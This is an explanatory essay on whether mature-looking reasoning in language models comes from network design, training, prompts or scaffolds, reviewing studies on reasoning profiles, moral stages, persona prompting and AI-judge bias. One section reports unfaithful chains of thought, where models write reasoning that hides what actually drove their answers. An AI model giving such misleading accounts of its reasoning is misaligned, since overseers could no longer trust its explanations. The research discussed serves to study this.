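# Whether mature reasoning in AI systems comes from architecture, from prompting or from their interaction

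## What is a reasoning profile, and what could make one mature?

A reasoning profile is the mix of reasoning behaviours that an AI system shows over many tasks, such as how often it plans before answering, how often it goes back over a step and how it signals a guess. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often seem to reason like a careful adult. They work through a problem in steps, catch some of their own mistakes, express doubt and keep to a position across a conversation. Some researchers trace this behaviour to the model itself and some to the instructions people give it. Others think the question is badly put, because the same instruction can greatly change how one model reasons and have very little effect on another.

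### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A page of argument takes several hundred of these rounds. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, describes the reasoning of language models as this repeated next-token prediction. The pick usually involves chance, so a model can answer the same question carefully on one run and carelessly on the next, which makes one impressive transcript weak evidence about a model's reasoning profile.

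Each round uses the model's weights and its context window. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Training fixes them, and a prompt does not change them. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own earlier output. If a chatbot becomes more careful halfway through a conversation, the change came from the context, because the weights stayed the same.

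The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train a model in stages. Pre-training on an enormous quantity of text and other material produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training then shapes how the base model behaves. Developers may train it on examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the right answer to a maths problem, and penalises others. In the year before the report appeared, capability gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models bigger.

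A prompt is the text people put into a model's context window to get a response. Companies usually place a system prompt before the conversation. It gives standing instructions on role, tone and rules, and the user may never see it. Prompts can also tell a model how to reason. The best-known example is asking it to think step by step, which leads many models to write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before the answer. Reasoning models do this without being asked because their developers trained them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about coffee beans, which live up high until ground and stay dry until drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then distorted each clue to fit. A reasoning model worked through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean.

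Many products also wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it memory, tools or repeated passes over a task. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI are scaffolds with a model inside. The scaffold controls what text enters the context window at each turn and runs the tools the model calls. When such a system checks its answer three times, an observer may not be able to tell whether the model did so unprompted or the scaffold instructed it to.

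### What counts as a profile, and as a mature one

Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, measured a model's profile as the percentage of its reasoning steps that fell into each of six kinds of thinking. They collected chains of thought from seven reasoning models on about 3,100 maths problems, then used another language model to divide each chain into steps and label every step. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, spent 32.9% of its steps carrying out procedures and 18.6% checking and judging. Two people also labelled a sample of 1,633 steps, and their labels agreed very closely with the automatic ones (a kappa above 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). The division into steps was checked less rigorously, by one author on 50 samples. Dividing the same chain more finely changes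 the percentages, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

A profile of this kind describes text. Anand and colleagues point out that it remains doubtful whether a written chain of thought matches the computation behind the answer or only rationalises it afterwards. In *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026) built a test of psychological development that both people and models can take. They treat a "stage" as a property of how a response is put together, not a lasting trait of whoever wrote it. That seems the right way to read a reasoning profile too.

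There is no agreed definition of a mature reasoning profile, or threshold at which a profile becomes mature. Even "reasoning" has many technical definitions, as John Pavlus notes in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), though they share the core idea of reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another. "Mature" adds a judgement of quality, and four marks cover most of what people seem to mean by the word.

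Sustained multi-step reasoning means that the model keeps an argument going and later steps use the earlier ones. Self-checking means that it tests its own work and changes the answer if the test fails. Simple repetition is easy to mistake for self-checking. In a sample chain that Zoumpoulidi and colleagues print, about a mechanic's takings on two days, the model announces a double-check and then repeats the same sums in the same order, which would catch an arithmetic slip but not a misreading of the question. Fitting uncertainty means that confidence matches accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers a model calls 70% certain are right. Consistency over time means holding the same position when someone rewords the question or the conversation runs long, and giving it up for a reason rather than under pressure.

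More of each is not always better. Longer reasoning can fail to improve accuracy, a problem researchers call overthinking. Consistency can also become rigidity. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) criticise the models they tested for making much the same kind of moral argument whatever the dilemma.

Some researchers instead use scales from psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment, through keeping to social expectations and rules, to abstract principles. Robert Kegan's stages of meaning-making track how far people can step back and examine the assumptions through which they see the world. Benjamin Bloom's levels of thinking, the source of the six labels in the maths study, are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. All three schemes describe human beings, and they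 pick out different things. A model that argued from universal principles without examining the assumptions behind them would rank high on Kohlberg's scale and lower on Kegan's. Bloom's levels hardly measure maturity, since some tasks, such as long multiplication, don't benefit from creativity.

### Four causes that often go under one name

Two systems may show different profiles because they differ in network design, weights, scaffold or prompt. The design includes how many layers the network has and how its attention works (the mechanism that gives some parts of the text more influence than others). Networks of identical design end up with different weights when developers train them on different data or reward different behaviour. "Architecture" properly means only the design, but writers often use it to include the weights as well, and sometimes the whole product.

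In *Species of Mind*, a preprint from November 2025, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek a battery of tests that psychologists use to follow cognitive development from childhood to early adulthood. Their introduction discusses earlier studies in which commercial chatbots took the Wechsler test, a standard IQ test for adults, and had different profiles of verbal, perceptual and memory scores, "reflecting their architecture". The differences may well be real, but architecture may not explain them. The chatbots came from Baidu, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and they also differ in training data, post-training, system prompts and surrounding software. They may even differ least in architecture, since most leading models are transformers, the family of networks built around attention. Outsiders cannot easily check, because companies disclose little about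 how they build their most advanced models.

The preprint's results give a reason to doubt what it says about architecture. On the main test of reasoning, ChatGPT scored 90.4%, Gemini 87.9% and DeepSeek 66.1%, against 69.6% for university students. A separate test asked for the shape missing from a four-by-four grid in which every row and column must hold one square, one triangle, one circle and one cross. On the easiest grids, ChatGPT scored 25% when the puzzles came in a PDF file and 100% when they came as screenshots, while eight-year-olds scored 87%. There were only a handful of grids at each level, so the percentages are coarse, but a jump that large is unlikely to be luck. Nobody had redesigned the network between the two attempts, but the input had changed, and perhaps also the software that prepared it for the model. Demetriou and colleagues take the recovery as a sign of the models'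 "unique architecture". A design that handles some formats badly could be part of the explanation, but this test cannot establish that.

Its successor, *Profiles of Mind* (2026), compares the same four model families with people on relating pieces of information, awareness of language, general and domain-specific reasoning, and awareness of one's own thinking. It also covers how the models rated themselves on features of artificial general intelligence. ChatGPT and Gemini beat university students in mathematics and causal reasoning, and all four did worse on visual and spatial tasks. The title no longer includes the word "architecture", but the abstract still refers to an "architectural gap" between symbolic and visuospatial thinking. The scores establish a gap between kinds of task, but not which of the four causes produced it.

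Even careful measurement can fail to separate the effects of training from those of the prompt. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues sensibly ran every model at the settings its developer recommends, but for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning those settings include a detailed system prompt. Phi-4-reasoning was also the outlier of the group, with recall making up 28.4% of its steps. They tentatively attribute this to a difference in training. The system prompt could also explain it, and only a run without that prompt could begin to separate the two explanations.

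Scaffolds are easy to overlook because a leaderboard usually gives one score for the model and its software together. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of a benchmark on which agents try to reproduce published research, includes comparisons that keep the model constant and change the scaffold. With Codex CLI, the systems repaired the existing code directly 82% of the time. With a scaffold called CORE-Agent, they did so only 49% of the time and more often resorted to rewriting it. According to *Mingbird* (2026), a paper on scaffolds for small models, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that changing the scaffold shifted a single model's results by up to 28 percentage points on a benchmark for general assistants. The scaffold's influence varies widely between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether different scaffolds rank the same models alike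 and reported 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another. It recommends trying several scaffolds before crediting the model with an advantage.

### Three positions on where the profile comes from

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that reasoning depends more on the model than on the scaffold. The researchers ran three models in two scaffolds more than 25,000 times, on tasks from eight scientific domains. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their analysis could explain, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records of their reasoning across all the combinations, and the researchers conclude that the remedy has to come from training. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the models ranged from GPT-4o, released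 in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, while both scaffolds were standard designs and so had little chance to affect the results. Kasat and colleagues also emphasize the model over prompting in their work on moral reasoning, where they call the high-minded style of the answers "baked in, not prompted out". Since they too mean baked in by training, neither study is evidence that the design of the network itself is responsible.

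The case for prompting starts from the fact that the same model can behave in qualitatively different ways depending on how someone frames the task, as Anand and colleagues observe of prompting research generally. Some recent work, described by Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, treats adopting a persona as basic to how language models behave, with the model selecting whichever character suits the context. On that view, a mature answer would be part of a role the model plays when the context calls for it, and another prompt would produce a hastier one. Sturgeon, Africa and Black found that prompting a model to speak as a character with outdated beliefs changed what it said but hardly changed what it represented internally as true. This weakens the case for prompting less than it may seem to, because a reasoning profile consists of what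 the model writes.

A harder problem for this view is that behaviour that seems to come from the persona may be the model's default. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed models as characters in worlds made from books and scripts, and compared each choice with what the same model did without the persona. In three out of four choices, the default was already consistent with the persona. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the persona.

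The remaining position is that the effect of each cause depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Stirring coffee without sugar doesn't sweeten it, and sugar left at the bottom sweetens it only a little. Together they make the coffee sweet, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the sweetness came from stirring. This claim is stronger than saying that model and prompt both matter. If an instruction to check one's work raised every model's accuracy by five points, both would matter but there would be no interaction. If it raised one model's accuracy by twenty points and left another's unchanged, there would be an interaction.

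*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model called Olmo-3-7B went from 42% to 78% accuracy on a set of maths problems when its reply opened with line breaks and the word "Okay". The researchers then replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data, and after that "Chicken" triggered the reasoning too. The cue is the start of the model's own reply rather than an instruction, but it enters the context window as any prompt does. People who credit the model for the reasoning can cite this result because training gave the word its effect, and people who credit the prompt can cite it because adding the word nearly doubled accuracy without changing the weights. The two sides disagree partly about what to hold fixed when asking where reasoning comes from.

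## Does a model keep its profile when the prompt changes?

In an appendix to their August 2026 study, Zoumpoulidi and colleagues tested whether the large share of recall in Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning came from its detailed system prompt. When they removed the prompt and ran the model again, recall fell from 28.4% of the reasoning steps to 27.6%, and no other share moved by more than half a percentage point. They conclude that the unusual profile comes from the model, not the prompt. The result is useful, but it covers only one prompt, one model and one kind of task.

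### What one deleted prompt can show

To compare this change with the differences between models, it helps to have a single number for the distance between two profiles. One way to get it is to take the difference in each of the six shares, ignore the plus and minus signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |p₆ − q₆|)

Here p₁ to p₆ are the six shares in one profile and q₁ to q₆ are the shares in the other. Halving avoids counting each change twice, since a percentage point lost from one category is added to another. The result is the percentage of steps that would need a different label to turn one profile into the other.

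| Share of reasoning steps (%) | Phi-4-reasoning, with system prompt | Phi-4-reasoning, without | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | 28.4 | 27.6 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Understanding | 21.0 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 18.8 |
| Applying | 26.9 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 33.4 |
| Analysing | 10.1 | 10.1 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| Evaluating | 12.7 | 13.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 |
| Creating | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Deleting the system prompt changed Phi-4-reasoning's shares by 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.1 points. The distance is half the sum of these changes, or 0.9 points. With its system prompt, Phi-4-reasoning is about 20 points from Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B are only about 4 points apart, although their designs differ. Qwen3-4B is a dense network, which uses all its weights for every token. Qwen3-30B is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many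 sub-networks.

The small gap between the Qwen3 models is weak evidence against the idea that network design sets the profile, because Alibaba trained both and probably trained them in similar ways. DeepSeek made its small models by distillation, which means training a small network on the outputs of a larger "teacher", in this case DeepSeek-R1. The versions built on Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, which come from different companies, are about 5 points apart, while the versions built on Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B are about 9 points apart. The Llama version is about 15 points from R1. Neither the family of the network nor the teacher predicts the profile very well.

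Changing the model produced a distance more than twenty times as large as changing the prompt did, but this doesn't show that the choice of model is that much more important, because the model change was much bigger. Replacing Phi-4-reasoning with Qwen3-4B changes the design, the training data, the post-training and the weights. Deleting the system prompt left much of the instructions in place. In both runs, the user prompt included instructions to solve the problem "step by step" and to finish with "The answer is X."

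Microsoft had also trained the model on that system prompt. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, print its text, which calls for "analysis, summarizing, exploration, reassessment, reflection, backtracing, and iteration". They kept it fixed throughout the final fine-tuning, which used more than 1.4 million examples. By the time anyone deleted the prompt, the habits it describes were probably already in the weights. The model's behaviour staying the same without the prompt therefore doesn't mean that prompts have no effect on reasoning.

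The user prompt may have contributed to the odd profile. Phi-4-reasoning's recall rises steeply towards the end of its reasoning, to about 55% of the steps, where most of the other models are checking. When Zoumpoulidi and colleagues read some examples, they found the model repeatedly restating its intended answer and the answer format given in the user prompt, which stayed in place in both runs. The researchers suspect that the model never learned to stop cleanly, because Microsoft gave it no reinforcement learning. If they are right, the repetition looks like an interaction between training, which left the model prone to restating instructions, and the prompt, which gave it an instruction to restate.

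A model's results can also stay the same across prompts for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. If the scoring software can't read its answers, for example, it will score badly under any prompt. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested Phi-4-reasoning on grade-school maths with three styles of prompt. Nearly every response contained a block of reasoning under all three, which fits the idea of a trained habit. But the scoring software could not find an answer in 234, 232 and 228 of the outputs under the three prompts.

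The question is part of the prompt, and changing it changes the model's profile a good deal. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also gave the models 250 arguments to test for logical validity and 250 questions about the order of adjectives. Carrying out procedures dominated in maths, gave way to analysing and understanding in the logic task, and stayed low throughout the adjective task. Within maths, competition problems also led to more analysis than grade-school problems. A model therefore keeps, at most, a way of handling a particular kind of task.

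Even for a single task, a model's profile depends on whether one reads its reasoning or its final answer. Across the seven models, checking and judging made up 18.8% of the steps in the reasoning but only 5.4% in the final answers. By the measure above, the two profiles are at least 25 points apart, more than the distance between any two of the seven models. A user who sees only the answer could easily think the model is less self-critical than its reasoning suggests.

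### Reasoning styles that resist instructions

Other work more strongly supports the view that models keep their own style. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your thoughts tell who you are*, collected about 24,000 chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models. A language model compared chains from two models at a time and described how they differed. A simple statistical classifier then used those descriptions to guess which of the two had written a new chain. When the models differed substantially in size, base model or speciality, the classifier was right 80–100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that shared a base were harder to tell apart. Smaller Qwen3 models more often repeated their reasoning without making progress or switched between hypotheses, while the largest more reliably checked that its approach suited the problem.

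A model with a recognisable reasoning style may still be able to change it. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by asking six open reasoning models to change how they reasoned. Each of its 300 questions came with an instruction, such as to reason in Hindi, use no commas or stay under a word limit. The models followed the instructions 57.3% of the time when these applied to the final answer, and 15.6% of the time when the same instructions applied to the reasoning. None of the models ever reasoned in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format, when asked to.

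This is good evidence that a chain of thought can be much less responsive to a prompt than the answer that follows it. There were exceptions, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used the requested language every time. The instructions also concerned format and length, not planning or checking. A model that fails to avoid commas when told to might still follow an instruction to test its answer by a second method. Further training on examples of reasoning that followed instructions raised one model's compliance from 11% to 27%, so training can at least partly change how a model's reasoning responds to prompts.

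### Moral reasoning under three prompts

In a March 2026 study of moral reasoning, Kasat and colleagues varied the prompt across many more models. They gave 13 models six moral dilemmas. The best known is the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford that could save his dying wife. One prompt only asked for a response, another told the model to reason step by step, and a third told it to respond as a moral philosopher. The researchers collected three answers for each combination, and AI judges assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages.

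The judges put 55% of the answers at stage 5 and 31% at stage 6, the two stages that appeal to abstract principles. For people, the paper's reference figures are about 15% and 5%, with around half at stage 4, where the reasoning rests on rules and social order. The mean stage was 5.20 with the plain prompt, 5.48 with the step-by-step reasoning prompt and 5.61 with the moral philosopher prompt. The difference between prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Means for individual models ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B.

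Kasat and colleagues call their explanation moral ventriloquism. Post-training rewards answers that people judge ethical, and such answers often mention rights, dignity and universal principles. A model can therefore learn the rhetoric of mature moral judgement without anything like the development that leads people to that judgement. The researchers call this a hypothesis. Their experiment shows that the models use this language, and they accept that only evidence from inside the models could show what produces it.

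Their most interesting evidence is a gap between models' justifications and their choices, which the researchers call moral decoupling. The two broadly matched for most models, but a few, most noticeably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give stage 5 or 6 justifications while choosing actions that the researchers associate with stage 3 or 4. For example, a model might argue that the right to life outweighs property and then advise Heinz to obey the law. If that happened often, it would be a real failure of consistency.

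But it is doubtful that an action has a stage. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, not whether they thought Heinz should steal the drug, and someone at any stage could argue either way. A person could advise obeying the law out of fear of punishment or because of a theory of the social contract. A more convincing test would check whether the stated reasons support the chosen action, without assigning the action a stage. The gap was smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Training in reasoning may help, although such models differ from the others in several ways.

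The claim that mature moral language is "baked in, not prompted out" has less support than it appears to, mainly because of the prompts tested. All three allow a high-stage answer, and the instruction to respond as a moral philosopher strongly encourages one. None has the model answer as a frightened child, a strict official or someone who cares only about getting caught. The experiment therefore shows that these models use high-stage language under three prompts that allow or encourage it, but not that they would keep using it under one that discouraged it.

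The plain prompt already averaged 5.20 out of 6, so the scale also kept any other prompt from raising the mean by more than 0.8. The rise of 0.41 from the plain prompt to the philosopher is about half of that maximum, and it is larger than the standard deviation under either prompt. A p-value of 0.15 means that differences at least this large would turn up about 15% of the time if the prompts had no effect. That is a reason to be cautious about claiming an effect, but it isn't evidence that there was none.

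The range of 0.41 between prompts also isn't directly comparable with the range of 1.00 between models, because the highest and lowest of thirteen averages will usually be further apart than the highest and lowest of three, even by chance alone. The exact figures are somewhat doubtful too, since the percentages at each stage imply an overall mean of 5.12, while the three prompt means average 5.43, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

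An average can also stay nearly the same while individual results change. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, switched the thinking mode of Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights, and tested how well they followed instructions. The overall pass rate fell by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but 10–20% of individual prompts switched between pass and fail, because thinking helped with planning the structure of a response and hurt with small details of wording. Individual moral answers could similarly change with little change in the mean stage.

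The argument that post-training is responsible also has problems. Kasat and colleagues found no significant main effect of training type (p = 0.065). They cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained for programming, as a partial control, and say that it had a sparser moral vocabulary and lower stage scores. But its mean score in their own list is 5.33, the same as DeepSeek-R1's and higher than those of six other models. Of the two findings, only the sparser vocabulary supports their account of where the rhetoric comes from.

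They also tested no pure base model. Their "Base-RLHF" group consists of models that had already gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training under suspicion. A comparison with base models would help, but it is hard to arrange. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) tried to include the base version of Llama 3.1 405B in a study of model personalities, but it could not follow the questions well enough to be included. Opening its reply differently might have worked better, just as "Okay" set off reasoning in the base model Olmo-3-7B.

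### Default profile and reachable range

Much of the disagreement over these results comes from confusing a model's default profile with its reachable range. The default profile is the one the model shows when the prompt asks for no particular style of reasoning. The reachable range is the set of all profiles that permitted prompts alone can produce in the model. Two models can have the same range but different defaults, or the same default even though one has a much wider range.

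The May 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues has evidence on both properties. Their test has 20 unfinished sentences, such as "When a promise is broken..." and "If I am asked to compromise...". How someone completes them roughly indicates their stage in Kegan's theory. Stage 2 responses are based on personal needs and what one can get in exchange, stage 3 responses on approval and belonging, and stage 4 responses on a value system of one's own. At stage 5, the respondent weighs even that system against others.

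To measure the models' defaults, the researchers gave the test to 29 models without a persona and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the answers. It placed 15 models at stage 4, Claude Opus 4.6 at stage 5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 at stage 3, and GPT-3.5 Turbo at stage 2. Newer models tended to score higher than older ones. The defaults seem to differ, at least in the kind of text the models write.

In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 23 descriptions of people, drawn from the literature on adult development and ranging from stage 2 to stage 5, and told it to answer six times as each person. Two trained raters who did not know the intended stages rated 46 of the 138 sets of answers. Their joint rating matched the intended stage exactly 65.2% of the time and was never more than half a stage away. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the differences came from the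 prompt alone.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's default was stage 4. Prompting moved it both up and down, so it can reach at least stages 2 to 5 on this test. Claude Opus 4.6's higher default doesn't mean it can produce anything on this test that Gemini can't. By the same reasoning, the moral dilemmas in the Kohlberg study probably measured something close to a default. The persona result uses Kegan's scale rather than Kohlberg's, so it doesn't refute the claim that moral reasoning resists prompting, but it makes that claim much harder to accept without a test that uses low-stage personas.

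The personas are limited evidence because only one model, Gemini, wrote them, and its system instruction was to reflect the person's developmental stage. The results were also suspiciously neat. An answer sheet written as a stage 4 person scored stage 4 on almost every sentence, whereas real people's scores varied from one sentence to the next. The personas seem closer to textbook illustrations of each stage than to convincing people. Even so, they differed recognisably from one another, which is enough to support a claim about the range of stages a model can reach.

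A neutral prompt is hard to write. The sentence-completion test told models to give "the first thought that comes to mind" and not to overthink, and it allowed one-word answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers such as "Disappointed" and "Relieved", and was rated at stage 2. Perhaps it would have written stage 3 answers if the instructions had asked for full sentences. The maths study has the same problem, because "step by step" already recommends a way of reasoning. A model's default always depends on the prompt, so researchers should report which one they used.

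"Every permitted prompt" should also include only prompts that describe how to reason without doing the reasoning. If a prompt could contain a finished answer and tell the model to copy it, almost any model could reach almost any profile, and the idea of a reachable range would be useless. Within this limit, one reliable success shows that a profile is in the reachable range. But because nobody can try every prompt, even a hundred failures might mean only that nobody has found the right wording.

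Sometimes a prompt brings out the style of good reasoning without the substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports how language models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The researchers put considerable effort into prompts meant to make the models follow legal reasoning. GPT-4.1 wrote text that could nearly pass for a professional's, and Claude 4's was polished too, but neither produced a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and grounded in the right provisions. These prompts apparently couldn't bring out professional reasoning in those models, though both are old by now and newer ones may well do better.

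### Do AI judges reward mature vocabulary?

All three psychological studies used language models to label or rate text. If the labelling or rating models count a mature style as maturity, the results will overstate maturity, most of all for the models with the best style. This risk is smallest in the maths study, because its labels describe what a step does rather than how good it is, and two people checked a large sample of them.

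The Kohlberg study's scores are more open to doubt because no human raters checked them. Its three judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, gave nearly the same mean stage (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35), but judges with the same bias would also agree. The study also found that models that wrote denser text and more complex sentences received higher stages, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.55, while the coherence of a response was not a significant predictor once other features were taken into account. One would expect this pattern if the judges were responding to style, but it doesn't prove that they were, because an argument from principle may need longer sentences.

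Research on AI judges in general makes the suspicion reasonable. *Faithful or Fabricated?* reviews earlier work in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers, then justified the choice by praising the surface form. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more relevant problem, "superficial reflection bias", in which phrases that merely imitate reasoning significantly changed the verdicts of reasoning models. A judge could therefore credit a response with self-checking that never took place, because the text contains signs of second thoughts.

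*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges in thinking mode were less susceptible to every bias it tested, including the preference for longer answers, than the same judges without thinking. In the 2025 study of reasoning models, system prompts warning judges about bias reduced it by up to 19%. Neither remedy eliminates bias, and a judge's verdict depends on its own prompt, much as the reasoning under test does.

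Xiao and colleagues provide the most useful check because they compared AI ratings with human ratings of real people. On questionnaires from 83 participants, the AI gave a mean stage of 3.44, slightly lower than the human raters' 3.62. Its ratings matched theirs exactly in 46.3% of cases and came within half a stage in 82.9%. These results count against the idea that AI judges inflate all scores.

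Ratings were higher when the participants asked their usual chatbots to assess them from their chat history. For the 69 people with complete data, the chatbots' mean rating was 4.15, compared with 3.67 from human raters of their questionnaires. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the medium, since people can seem more independent-minded in conversation with a chatbot than on a questionnaire. But the raters also differed, and a chatbot might rate its own user too favourably. In either case, long conversations are a risky basis for judging maturity, and most people form their impression of a model from them.

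### Does the written reasoning reflect the process behind the answer?

Suppose a question contains a hint that the answer is B. The model picks B because of the hint, then writes an argument for B that never mentions the hint. Even if the argument is sound, researchers would call this chain of thought unfaithful, because it doesn't reflect the process that led to the answer.

Kasat and colleagues rely on two earlier studies of the problem. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in 2023 that chains of thought can systematically misrepresent what caused a model's prediction. In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues extended the finding to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Kasat and colleagues summarise that paper as showing that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had arrived at their answers.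 Training a model to reason at length evidently doesn't make its explanations of its answers reliable.

A later study of counting, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), examined such failures in 697 chains of thought that ended in a wrong count. In 434 of them (about 62%), a reader could not have derived the final number from the written reasoning. Some described the counting without doing any arithmetic, some broke off, and some contradicted the answer that followed. Others ended by confirming a number that had appeared before any counting began. Several models used the same template whether they were counting correctly or had already lost count, so the form of the reasoning gave little warning of an error.

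These were failures on a single kind of task, and the study covered only a sample of the correct chains, so the 62% can't be generalized to all reasoning. Still, it complicates measuring a profile by labelling steps, because a sentence announcing a check is labelled "evaluating" whether or not the check could have changed anything. In the maths study, the mix of steps did predict correct answers slightly better than the length of the reasoning alone, raising accuracy from 62.3% to 63.1%.

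A chain of thought can influence the answer even if it omits something else that did, because it is in the context window when the model writes the answer. In their study of twelve reasoning models, Chen and colleagues brought the reasoning style of small Qwen3 models closer to that of the largest one at inference time. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by 3.3–5.7%. Changing the style should not have helped if the words had no connection with the computation.

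## What does the network's architecture make possible?

A chain of thought can affect the answer because a transformer performs only a limited number of steps in sequence before each token. The network is a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical model with eight billion weights. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, and attention lets it draw on earlier positions in the text. After the last layer, the model has to produce a token. A longer text gives each layer more to compute in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a single pass as a shallow circuit that gets wider as the input grows but never deeper. To make the computation deeper, the model has to write a token and take it back in as input.

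### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose nine lockers each contain a slip of paper with the number of another locker. The slips, in no particular order, are 4→9, 8→5, 1→7, 6→3, 9→2, 5→1, 2→6, 7→4 and 3→8. Someone starts at locker 1 and follows eight slips. Where do they end up?

A model that is allowed to write out its steps can write 7, 4, 9, 2, 6, 3, 8, 5. Each number takes one pass through the network and one lookup, because the number just written is the one to look for next. Eight hundred slips would take eight hundred passes through the same network.

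A model that must answer immediately has to do everything within its layers. It could use one layer to follow each slip, but it is faster to work on all the slips at once in each layer. The first round combines the entries for lockers 1 and 7 to show that two steps from 1 lead to 4, and does the same for every other locker. The second round joins pairs of two-step jumps, so four steps from 1 lead to 2. The third joins pairs of four-step jumps and reaches locker 5, the right answer. Each extra round doubles the distance, so a modest number of layers could in principle follow quite a long chain. But developers fix the number of layers when they design the network, so some chains will always be too long for this method.

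Mistakes accumulate when a model reasons in writing. If each lookup is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the model gets eight in a row right about 92% of the time, but a hundred in a row only about 37% of the time. Long written reasoning therefore needs either very reliable steps or a model that goes back to check them.

### How much do written steps add?

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering, measured relative to the input length, n.

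| Tokens written before the answer | Rough number when n = 1,000 | What a transformer can then do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | 10 | Slightly more at most, with no known practical example |
| About n | 1,000 | Imitate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Decide whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two points |
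| Any polynomial in n | Depends on the polynomial | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. In symbols,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written tokens. TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and SPACE(t + log n) is the set it can solve with about t + log n memory. A further upper bound is that a transformer with t written tokens can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve in roughly t² + n² steps, so with a polynomial number of tokens it can solve only problems solvable in polynomial time.

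The limits are better supported than the capabilities. Both assume that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The claim that a transformer without written steps can't imitate every finite-state machine also depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than slightly deeper ones. But the capabilities also assume an idealised transformer. Its attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects, it can't attend to the current token, and it uses a modified form of normalisation, the step that rescales numbers between layers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, who found that even with finite precision, a chain of thought lets a network with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems.

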